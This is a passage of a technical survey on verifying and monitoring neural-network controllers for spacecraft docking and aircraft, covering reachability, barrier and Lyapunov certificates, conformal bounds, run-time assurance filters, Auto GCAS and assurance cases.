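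The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Until then, a docking team that wants certificates may have to choose a slower solver. It could also run two independently written solvers on each property, which would catch many bugs but not an error that both share.

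## Proving that controller and vehicle together stay safe

A docking craft can break its speed limit even if a solver has proved that its controller brakes firmly whenever it should. Suppose full thrust slows the craft by only 0.0005 m/s each second. At 100 m it is closing at 0.38 m/s, under the limit of 0.4 m/s, and the controller brakes at full thrust from there on. At 25 m the craft is still closing at 0.26 m/s, above the limit of 0.25 m/s there, even though every command was correct. With thrusters this weak, any speed above about 0.37 m/s at 100 m leads to a violation later.

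A proof about the vehicle's trajectory needs a model of the vehicle, meaning a formula that gives the next state from the current state and the command. Engineers can then follow all possible states forward in time, or look for a boundary that the vehicle can never cross.

### Enclosing every state the craft can reach

The reachable set contains all states that a vehicle can enter from a given set of starting states under its controller. Engineers can rarely calculate it exactly, so they calculate a larger set that certainly contains it:

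1. Choose a box of starting states, such as distances from 99 to 100 m and closing speeds from 0.30 to 0.32 m/s.
2. Use a network solver's bounds to find the range of commands the controller could give anywhere in the box.
3. Apply the vehicle model to find a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that the new box contains no unsafe state, and repeat from there.

If the first 600 boxes are all safe, no trajectory from the starting box breaks the limit in the first 600 steps. If a box contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the craft may be unable to reach that part of the box.

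The boxes tend to grow with time even when the real states draw together. Take a simple controller that removes 10 percent of the craft's excess speed over 0.2 m/s every second. For speeds from 0.30 to 0.32 m/s, it slows the craft by 0.010 to 0.012 m/s, so the true speeds one second later run from 0.290 to 0.308 m/s. A plain interval calculation subtracts the strongest braking from the lowest speed and the weakest braking from the highest, which gives 0.288 to 0.310 m/s. Interval bounds ignore the fact that this controller never brakes hardest at the lowest speed, and the same error enters every later step:

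| Time | True range of speeds (width) | Calculated range (width) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.007 m/s | 0.052 m/s |
| 30 s | 0.0008 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 60 s | 0.00004 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The calculated range is useless after one minute, but the last 100 m of an approach take almost six minutes. Linear bounds would remove the error here because this controller follows a linear formula. With a neural network, which is not linear, some error remains at each step. Engineers can also split the starting box into smaller boxes, but dividing each variable's range into ten pieces produces 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six.

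*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes better bounds by also taking into account how fast the network's slope changes. The paper tests this on a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, with six state variables. A small network steers the drone past two spherical obstacles. The better bounds substantially reduced the number of pieces the solver had to examine.

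In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to use reachability to prove that a learned docking controller always brings the spacecraft to its target, but they did not succeed. Working forward, they could not find a sequence of sets of states that ended entirely inside the docking region. Working backward from that region, they had difficulty finding large enough sets of earlier states. They also divided the states into a grid and recorded which cells the spacecraft could move between. Some of these moves formed loops, so the method could not rule out that the spacecraft circles forever, and dividing the cells further only produced longer loops.

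*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) trains a network to approximate the set of states from which a spacecraft can dock safely. The network can handle more state variables than a grid, but unlike a grid it provides no proof of safety, since nobody has yet verified it. The method also assumes that there are no disturbances and that the target does not tumble.

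### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state whose properties prove that the vehicle never enters an unsafe region. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions:

- B > 0 in every unsafe state
- B ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B is decreasing wherever B = 0

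Under the first condition, no unsafe state lies on the safe side of the boundary B = 0. Under the second, the vehicle starts on the safe side. To become unsafe, it would have to cross B = 0 while B was rising, which the third condition rules out. The proof doesn't require calculating a trajectory, so no error builds up and the proof holds for all time.

For the docking craft, engineers can try the speed limit itself as the barrier:

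B = v − 0.2 − 0.002 × d

If a is the deceleration in m/s², B changes at a rate of 0.002 × v − a. The third condition therefore requires a > 0.002 × v for every state on the limit. At 500 m the craft must slow by more than 0.0024 m/s each second, and at contact by more than 0.0004 m/s each second. A solver can check whether the controller always commands enough deceleration.

With the weak thrusters, the condition fails beyond 25 m, so the limit cannot serve as the barrier. Engineers need a barrier that curves below the limit and passes through about 0.37 m/s at 100 m. With more variables, a suitable shape becomes hard to guess, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the barrier.

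A barrier certificate does not prove that the craft will dock. The controller that parks 60 m from its target satisfies all three conditions. To rule this out, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a store of energy that drains away:

- V = 0 at the goal
- V > 0 everywhere else
- V decreases at every step until the vehicle reaches the goal

Under the first two conditions, V is lowest only at the goal. The third rules out stopping anywhere else, because V would stay the same, and circling, because V would have to rise for the vehicle to return to an earlier state.

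### A verified docking controller

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined both kinds of certificate for a simulated spacecraft that docks in two dimensions. Their model uses the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for two spacecraft on nearby orbits:

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ ÷ m

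ÿ = −2nẋ + Fᵧ ÷ m

Here x and y are the craft's position relative to the target. One dot marks velocity and two dots mark acceleration. The target's orbital rate n is 0.001027 radians per second, the craft's mass m is 12 kg, and each thrust force F lies between −1 and 1 newton. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance, almost the same as the limit in the invented example.

The certificate is a single function V with three constants, α > β and ε > 0:

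- V ≤ β in every starting state
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state
- from any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in the next step

V starts at or below β and can only fall, so the craft never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lowest value and falls by at least ε at each step, so the craft must reach the goal in finitely many steps.

The controller has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two of 30. After the controller learned to dock by reinforcement learning, the researchers ran a loop:

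1. Train the controller and the certificate together until they meet the conditions at every sampled state.
2. Ask the solver Marabou for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to the first step.
4. Stop when no such state exists, or after 12 hours.

The basic method almost always ran out of time. It improved when the researchers fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions instead of training them. They then built a chain of controllers, each of which brings the craft to states from which the next one provably takes over. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded for craft that start at rest within a square around the target:

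| Method | ±1 m | ±2 m | ±3 m | ±4 m | ±5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic certificate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With fixed values | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of controllers | – | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The longest chains reached ±11 m with five controllers. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five runs at each stage. The original benchmark lets the craft start up to 150 m away, so the proof covers less than 1 percent of the possible starting area.

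The guarantee of docking is also limited. The researchers set ε to 0.0000001, so if V had to fall by 1, the proof would allow 10 million steps, or 116 days at one step per second, though similar networks typically docked in 50 to 60 steps in simulation. The model does not track fuel, so the certificate does not rule out the craft running out before it docks. The proof also checks the speed only at the end of each step, assumes that the controller receives the craft's exact position and includes no disturbances.

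In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues proved a weaker property over a larger square, ±25 m. From every state in it, with velocities up to 0.2 m/s in each direction, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed falls within 12 steps. Speed cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually start to move towards the target. This proof doesn't show that the craft reaches the target or that it stays within the speed limit.

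### More dimensions and disturbances

Later methods build the proof into training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues calculate the training error over whole sets of states, using bounds that can only overestimate it. When the error reaches zero, the barrier conditions hold everywhere, and no separate check is needed.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in under ten minutes. They proved contraction, which means that any two nearby trajectories move closer together at a guaranteed rate. A quadrotor pushed off its planned path would then return to it. One step of the proof would have needed more than 10³⁰ checks by the obvious method, but a mathematical shortcut reduced this to 1,024. The guarantee applies only while the vehicle stays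 inside a certain region of states. The contraction condition does not ensure that it stays there, so a team would have to prove this separately, for example with a barrier.

Few of these proofs include wind or other disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for wind on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. With this wind, V falls everywhere except in a small region around the hover point, so the proof shows that the quadrotor gets close to that point but not that it settles exactly there. The wind can change the quadrotor's speed by at most 0.003 m/s each second, about 0.03 percent of the pull of gravity, which is much weaker than the effect of typical outdoor wind. The paper also considers only horizontal positions within 0.4 m of the centre.

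These results are for particular models, so it is hard to predict how a method will do on another vehicle. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) uses networks that satisfy one of the Lyapunov conditions automatically, and can enlarge the region where stability is proved without retraining. It leaves systems with more dimensions to future work.

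### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

A controller that uses camera images is harder to verify, because the vehicle model must also predict the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) addressed this problem for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A second network generates the images, as in the competition's taxiing queries. This reduces the input from 128 pixels to a few numbers, so the researchers could use ordinary reachability methods to follow the aircraft's path.

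According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the earlier work shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale. It also replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof therefore applies to an aircraft that sees simplified copies of artificial images.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) checks how well such a generator matches the camera, both for taxiing and for a car's emergency braking. It runs the same image software on generated images and on real images not used to train the generator, then compares the position estimates. Comparing estimates is a better test than comparing how the images look, because the controller responds only to the estimate. But the comparison plots show the median and the middle half of the estimates,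 and safety depends on the largest errors.

The docking team could leave out the images and model only the error in distance. Suppose it assumes that the image software is never wrong by more than 5 m. If the software overestimates the distance by 5 m, the calculated speed limit will be 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 m/s too high. The proof can still succeed if the controller is designed to stay 0.01 m/s below the calculated limit. The proof would not apply to the sun-glare approach, where the error was 50 m, which corresponds to 0.1 m/s.

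The mathematical part of the argument is certain, but the guarantee also depends on the 5 m error limit, which the team can only measure. If errors stay within 5 m on all 3,000 independent test images, larger errors probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of images taken under the same conditions. At one image per second, the last 100 m take about 347 images. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error larger than 5 m over that distance could be as high as 29 percent.

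### Proof compared with a statistical audit

A team that cannot prove its controller safe can test it repeatedly and report statistics. Jain and Linares (2026) did this in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* for docking policies that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had helped to design. The language model, which never flew the spacecraft, chose settings such as network size and the amount of training data, trained a policy, read the score and tried again.

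The simulated craft starts 40 to 110 m away on the far side of the target. It has to fly around a forbidden sphere with a radius of 5 m and stop at a point just outside it. The score is roughly the average final distance from that point in metres, with a penalty for time inside the sphere.

Training starts from random numbers, so the same settings can produce a good network in one run and a bad one in the next. To measure this variation, the researchers first trained ten networks with the default settings, which scored 8.45 on average with a standard deviation of 1.55. After 23 experiments, the language model's best single score was 0.33. When the researchers retrained with those settings and ten new random seeds, the scores averaged 0.61 and varied a lot. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so they chose it. All ten of its versions stayed out of the sphere and docked from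 at least 80 percent of the 128 test starts.

| | Mandal and colleagues | Jain and Linares |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
| Starting states | Every state at rest within ±11 m | 128 samples from 40 to 110 m |
| What they examined | One chain of five controllers | Ten networks from the same settings |
| Safety result | No violation is possible in the model | No violation occurred in the tests |

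The audit shows that the settings reliably produce good networks, which is useful to a team that expects to retrain, because a proof about one network no longer applies once its weights change. But the spacecraft will carry only one of the ten networks, and 128 starts without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The audit tested the learned policy together with the filter that, in operation, corrects any thrust command that would take the craft into the sphere. Without the filter, even well-trained policies pass through the edge of the sphere. Jain and Linares describe the filter as a soft assurance rather than a guarantee.

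### The InnoCube flight

Proofs and simulator tests depend on a model of the vehicle, and a flight can show where that model is wrong. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) flew a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from two German universities, launched in January 2025. The controller turns the satellite by changing the speed of three spinning wheels. Once a second, it takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, and outputs one command per wheel.

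The researchers trained it entirely in simulation. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent, added sensor noise based on tests in a vacuum chamber, and varied the strength of magnetic disturbances. The training rewarded pointing within about 1 degree of the target.

On 30 October 2025 the first version brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its commanded orientation in 114 seconds. The researchers had tightened the safety limits since training, so they trained the controller further to respect a lower rotation rate. In December the new version met the 1-degree target in all six turns from different orientations and, two days later, in all seven repeats of a single turn. In the same two tests, the satellite's existing controller met the target in two of six turns and three of seven. The comparison favors the learned controller, because engineers had tuned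 the older one for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) also treats the older controller's results as context.

The 1-degree figure depends on the gyroscopes' accuracy, because InnoCube has no star tracker and the researchers calculated its orientation from gyroscope readings alone. If the gyroscopes drifted, both the controller and the people evaluating it would have used the same wrong angle.

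Several safeguards made the experiment acceptable. An independent monitor would have switched the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit, but it never had to intervene. Each unsupervised test lasted at most 15 minutes. InnoCube can also tumble safely with its wheels off, because its solar panels still collect enough power. A spacecraft 20 m from another one could not safely switch off and drift, so the docking team would need a different fallback.

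InnoCube's wheels behaved differently in orbit than in simulation. Some took up to 20 seconds to respond after the controller switched them on. They sometimes failed to follow commands at low speeds, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In the repeated turns, the satellite needed 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The controller still worked, but a proof based on the simulation would have assumed wheels that respond at once, so even a correct proof might not have applied to the real satellite.

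The flight tested far fewer situations than a proof would cover. The paper reports 15 turns by the final controller. All were successful, but that rules out only failure rates above about 18 percent. Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification to complement the monitor.

Flight data can also supply the numbers that a proof needs. If the docking craft's thrusters responded 20 seconds late, a craft at 100 m closing at 0.4 m/s would coast 8 m and exceed the limit there, which is 0.384 m/s. After seeing such a delay in flight, the team could add it to the model and prove again, with a larger margin, that the craft stays within the speed limit. The team should allow for a delay of more than 20 seconds, because a few flights are unlikely to show the longest possible delay.

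## Limiting a learned controller during flight

A proof about the docking controller no longer applies once the team retrains it, and the team may never obtain one for software that works from camera images. Run-time assurance offers protection without such a proof. It checks the controller's commands during the flight and changes those that would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its usual parts:

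- a primary controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network or a person
- a monitor that watches the vehicle's state and the controller's commands
- a backup controller simple enough to verify
- switching logic that decides when the backup takes over and when it hands control back

The monitor works the same way whatever the primary controller is, so engineers can replace a network without verifying the monitor again. This suits satellites such as InnoCube. Djebko and colleagues report that it can store several networks as files of about 105 kB and that operators can choose one by radio command. The 2021 tutorial still advises engineers to have some confidence in the primary controller, because run-time assurance is meant to add to that confidence, not replace it.

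### Switching and filtering

Suppose the docking craft is 100 m from its target and closing at 0.39 m/s when the controller asks for an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² towards the target for one second. That would bring the craft to 0.44 m/s, where the limit is about 0.40 m/s. With an acceleration of a, the speed after one second is 0.39 + a and the distance is 100 − 0.39 − a ÷ 2. The speed limit therefore requires

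0.39 + a ≤ 0.2 + 0.002 × (99.61 − a ÷ 2)

which gives a ≤ 0.0092 m/s².

A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the craft within its limit, so it reduces the command from 0.05 to about 0.009 m/s². A switch rejects the command and hands control to the backup. If the backup brakes at 0.05 m/s², the craft slows to 0.34 m/s. The controller's next command is safe, so the craft speeds up to 0.39 m/s and the backup takes over again. The thrusters would reverse every second, wasting fuel and wearing out valves. Engineers can prevent this by latching the switch so the backup stays in control until the craft meets a set condition or an operator resets the switch.

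Blending is a compromise between the two. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mix the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre and give the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In the docking example, combining 59 percent of the controller's command with 41 percent of full braking would also produce 0.009 m/s².

The system was tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. It enforced limits on altitude and g-force (acceleration as a multiple of gravity) and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. The system can also supervise a neural network, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot.

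### A backup for every permitted state

A vehicle can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid exceeding them. The 2021 tutorial gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot brake in time. The monitor must therefore permit only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe.

For the docking craft with weak thrusters, which brake at only 0.0005 m/s², the monitor has to step in at about 0.37 m/s at 100 m, although the limit there is 0.4 m/s. If the backup's job is to stop the craft before it reaches the target, the highest safe speed at 100 m is lower still:

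√(2 × 0.0005 × 100) ≈ 0.32 m/s

Engineers can calculate the boundary of the safe states before flight, for example with a barrier certificate. Otherwise, the monitor can simulate the backup from the state each command would lead to. It allows the command only if the simulated craft stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can safely remain. For a spacecraft, this could be a parking orbit, an ellipse around the target that the craft can follow without using fuel.

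Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tried both kinds of monitor with both kinds of intervention. Their simulated craft had a speed limit of the same form as the one in the invented example, and a deliberately aggressive controller. All four combinations kept the craft safe. The table shows their average computing times as multiples of the fastest:

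| Monitor | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary worked out beforehand | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Backup simulated in flight | 11.3 | 13.3 |

The switch that relied on simulated backups alternated rapidly between the two controllers. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filters for real operations if the computer is fast enough, because filters interfere least and handle several limits at once.

The guarantee behind these results is weaker than the paper suggests. The monitors simulated the backup for only five seconds, which is too short to show that the craft would reach its parking orbit. The proof that the thrusters are strong enough also seems to leave out the craft's mass. It compares a thrust of 1 newton with a required acceleration of about 0.29 m/s², but 1 newton accelerates a 12 kg craft at only 0.083 m/s². With the mass included, the same formula guarantees the speed limit out to about 2.9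 km rather than 10 km.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The speed filter works only if the distance reading is right. In the sun-glare approach, it would have allowed the controller's speed of 0.5 m/s because it would have used the same false reading of 150 m.

A second monitor should therefore check whether the craft is still within its ODD. Some of these checks are simple. The monitor can reject a distance reading that drops from 95 m to 60 m in one second, or raise an alarm when a sensor stops sending data. It can also detect a risk of glare without using the image, by calculating the angle between the camera and the sun from the craft's orbit and orientation.

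Other unfamiliar conditions are harder to list in advance, so engineers also calculate a novelty score by comparing each image with the training images. The network's own uncertainty estimate is a poor substitute because, as Grosvenor and colleagues note, such estimates get worse when the data change.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns past errors into a bound with an exact guarantee. The team measures the distance error on n calibration images that it did not use for training, sorts the errors by size, and takes the k-th smallest as the bound q, where

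k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If E is the error on the next image, then

P(E ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The only assumption in the proof is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank. The network can be of any kind, and the errors can follow any distribution.

With 999 calibration images and α = 1 percent, the bound is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 4 m, the filter should assume the craft may be 4 m closer than reported. In the example at 100 m, this cuts the permitted acceleration from 0.009 to 0.001 m/s².

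The 99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so the true figure for its own set could be slightly lower. It also applies to a single image, and the last 100 m of an approach produce about 347 images, so three or four of them could exceed the bound. To cover a whole approach, the team can record only the largest error from each past approach. With 40 past approaches, the largest of those 40 errors gives a bound that holds throughout the next approach with a probability of at least 40 ÷ 41, or 97.6 percent.

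But the sun was behind the camera in all 40, so an approach into the sun is not exchangeable with them and the guarantee does not apply to it. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for a known change in conditions by giving some calibration data more weight, but reweighting can't help if none of the data contain glare.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for a novelty alarm. If the team chooses the threshold so that at most 1 percent of familiar images exceed it, the method guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms but not on the rate of missed ones. Even at 1 percent, the monitor would raise three or four false alarms in the last 100 m. It could wait for three unusual images in a row before raising an alarm, but this would delay every real alarm by two seconds.

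Suppose 5 of every 100 approaches involve glare, and the team can choose between two settings. As in the earlier trial, a needless hold does 1 unit of harm and continuing when the distance is wrong does 9:

| Alarm setting | Needless holds | Glare approaches missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| Less sensitive | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.4 |

The less sensitive setting is slightly better. If a missed alarm did 99 units of harm, the total would be 28.9 for the sensitive setting and 150.4 for the less sensitive one, so the sensitive setting would be far better. The 2021 tutorial compares lift doors with fighter jets. Designers of lift doors can accept many false alarms because a door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds. An unnecessary pull-up interrupts a jet's mission, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots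 to switch the system off.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies run-time assurance with a human pilot as the primary controller. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map, and intervenes at the last instant. The F-16 version has one backup manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

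In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers of Auto GCAS wanted it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a maximum pull-up would only just clear the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance. At the average descent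 rate of the Arizona dive, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division repeated these figures when she announced that Israel would install Auto GCAS on its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). The US Navy will add the system to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

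The number of saves is impressive, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 98 percent as the share of preventable ground collisions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes this figure as a design goal of preventing up to 98 percent of past accidents.

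Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, an air safety investigators' society. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what had changed their minds. The main reason was that the system rarely intervened unnecessarily. The pilots had also seen it work in tests, and it used the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrows on the display helped them anticipate an automatic pull-up by moving towards each other as it approached.

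Lyons and colleagues raised the possibility that the arrows would also encourage overreliance, because a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. Test pilots may not be typical, and Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year follow-up study of operational pilots. In first-year results published in 2017, Ho and colleagues found that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system, partly because of the lives it had saved. They also found that the arrows might change how pilots fly.

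### Testing spacecraft autonomy in stages

Nobody wants to fly an autonomous spacecraft without more tests, but the most useful tests require flying it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call this a "trust gap" and propose to close it in stages:

1. Simulate the spacecraft, first with simple physics and then in detail.
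2. Run the controller on the flight processor, connected to the simulator.
3. Add real control electronics, sensors and actuators.
4. Use robots to imitate the spacecraft's motion, especially to test cameras and physical contact.
5. Test the controller in orbit.

The controller's commands affect the data it receives next. Traditional tests often replay recorded data, which doesn't change in response to the commands, so they can't show whether small mistakes build up.

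The researchers applied most of the framework to a neural network on a small satellite. The network chose where to point a sensor, which had to point at least 45 degrees away from the sun. After thousands of simple simulations, they ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the control electronics. They skipped the robots because the network used no camera. In the processor tests, they found an error in the pointing commands and saw that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle.

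In orbit, the sensor stayed clear of the sun, and the satellite's orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the ground results. The researchers produced the ground results after the flight, using its actual starting conditions, which is easier than predicting a flight.

They also used the flight data to evaluate a monitor called BetterNet, which estimates from the network's internal values whether the satellite will meet its requirements. Its estimate started to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite strayed more than 30 degrees from its commanded direction at about 1,250 seconds. The warning of almost six minutes is useful, but it comes from a single event. The network was also working properly at the time, since it had to turn the sensor away from the sun.

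The satellite's framework includes a safety filter, but the researchers left its results for a later paper. InnoCube's flights also provide little evidence about interventions, because the satellite never broke a limit. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes what its monitor would have done: stopped the controller, left the wheels without commands, cut their power after a delay and waited for an operator to reset it. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported an aircraft flight test of a neural collision avoidance network with run-time assurance.

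A docking team should test its monitor before a fault occurs. It could load a network designed to accelerate towards the limit, much as the F-16 pilot deliberately did, and fly it first at a safe distance from the target.

### Whether the monitor only moves the problem

One objection to run-time assurance is that it replaces the hard problem of verifying a network with two other hard problems, measuring the vehicle's state and specifying what is safe.

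In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time, each with a neural network that adjusted its speed to stay 100 m from the others. They falsified the satellite navigation data with position errors of up to 60 m that made the traffic look safer than it was. They tested two filters that calculated the most dangerous situation consistent with the data. Using this worst case to override the network's commands made almost no difference, while giving it to the network as input cut near-collisions by 90 percent.

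Zongo and Wei conclude that it is better to leave the decision to a network that has learned to avoid conflicts than to override it. However, the filter that overrode commands had no reliable backup. It looked one second ahead, could change only the drone's speed, and picked the least bad option when none was safe. The result is stronger evidence against filters that let a vehicle reach states they cannot rescue it from than against overriding in general. Feeding the network a pessimistic input does not guarantee safety either, because the network is unverified.

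The objection about specification is harder to answer. A filter that enforces only the speed limit would let the craft wait 60 m from its target until the fuel runs out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly argues that most monitors in autonomous cars prevent collisions but do not check whether the car can still complete its journey. A docking team could add a rule that the craft must always keep enough fuel to retreat, but only if the team anticipates the need for it.

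The main reply is that the remaining problem is much smaller. The speed filter checks one inequality with two measured numbers, while the image software takes in 307,200 pixels. Engineers can verify the filter completely, and its proof stays valid when they retrain the network. They can also add a laser rangefinder, which measures distance without a neural network, and test it against known distances in different lighting. A craft that holds its position whenever the laser and the camera disagree by more than 5 m would stop in the sun-glare approach, where they would differ by 50 m.

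This reply is convincing when safety depends on a few quantities that a simple sensor can measure. It is much weaker when the monitor has to interpret images. For example, if the craft must avoid the solar panels of a tumbling target, the monitor must locate the panels, which is as hard as the controller's own task.

### What to tell the operator

Auto GCAS notifies the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and records data about each manoeuvre. It also warns the pilot when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre to work. Operators need this kind of warning as much as they need to be told about an intervention, because they may otherwise rely on protection that is not there.

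A docking filter may change commands every few seconds, and an alert each time would soon train operators to ignore it. The display could sort events by what the operator has to do:

| Event | What to show |
|---|---|
| Filter makes a small change | No alert; a running count and the size of the changes |
| Filter blocks most of a command | The limit involved, the command requested and the command applied |
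| Backup takes over | The cause, what the craft is doing now, how long it can continue, and who must hand control back |
| Monitor or backup fails | Which protection is missing |

The size of the filter's changes matters because a filter that works well can hide a controller's faults. In the example at 100 m, the craft never exceeds its speed limit, so its path looks normal. But the controller commands more than five times the permitted acceleration when it should be preparing to brake. If this continues for a minute, the operator should probably abort the approach, even though the craft has not exceeded any limit.

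When the backup takes over, the message should give the operator enough information to choose the next step. For the sun-glare approach, it might read: "Holding at 100 m. Camera and laser differ by 50 m. Sun in camera view. Fuel for 40 minutes. Reset required to continue." The operator then knows that the craft will not resume the approach by itself, and can wait for the sun to move out of view or order a retreat.

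## Assembling the evidence for approval

Before the docking craft flies, someone outside the team has to decide whether its proofs, tests, monitors and operator trials show that the risk is acceptable. An aviation authority makes that decision for aircraft, while for spacecraft it is usually made by a review board at the agency or company that owns the mission. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each with specific evidence.

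### A claim tree for the docking craft

Suppose the team's main claim is that in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches within the ODD, the craft docks or retreats without breaking its speed limit. This claim depends on the seven smaller claims in the table below. For each one, the last column gives a circumstance that would defeat it even if the evidence were sound.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
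|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every important hazard | Hazard analysis, simulated approaches, explanations of what drives the braking | A requirement nobody thought of, such as the missing requirement to dock |
| If the distance reading is accurate to 5 m, the filter keeps the craft within its limit | Proof based on a model of the craft | Thrusters that respond later than the model assumes |
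| If the camera is wrong by more than 5 m, the laser check stops the approach | Tests of the laser in conditions that mislead the camera | A condition that affects both sensors and is missing from the tests |
| The monitor recognises conditions outside the ODD | Calculated sun angle, tests with unfamiliar images | An unfamiliar image with a normal novelty score |
| The backup can hold or retreat from every state the filter permits | Reachability analysis, a flight test at a safe distance | A stuck valve or too little fuel |
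| Operators abort when the automatic protection fails | Simulator trial with seeded failures | Operators who are less alert in service than in the trial |
| The software on board is the version the team examined | File checksums, repeated tests on the flight processor | A late retraining or a new compiler |

Explanations support the first claim because they can reveal a missing requirement. They also support the claim about the monitor, because simulator tests that trace the camera's error to glare give engineers a reason to make the monitor track the sun's angle. But a faithful explanation can still describe an unsafe controller.

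If the team retrained the controller, the filter's proof would still hold, but they would have to repeat the simulated approaches, because the filter cannot ensure that a bad controller will dock the spacecraft.

### How far failure-free testing goes

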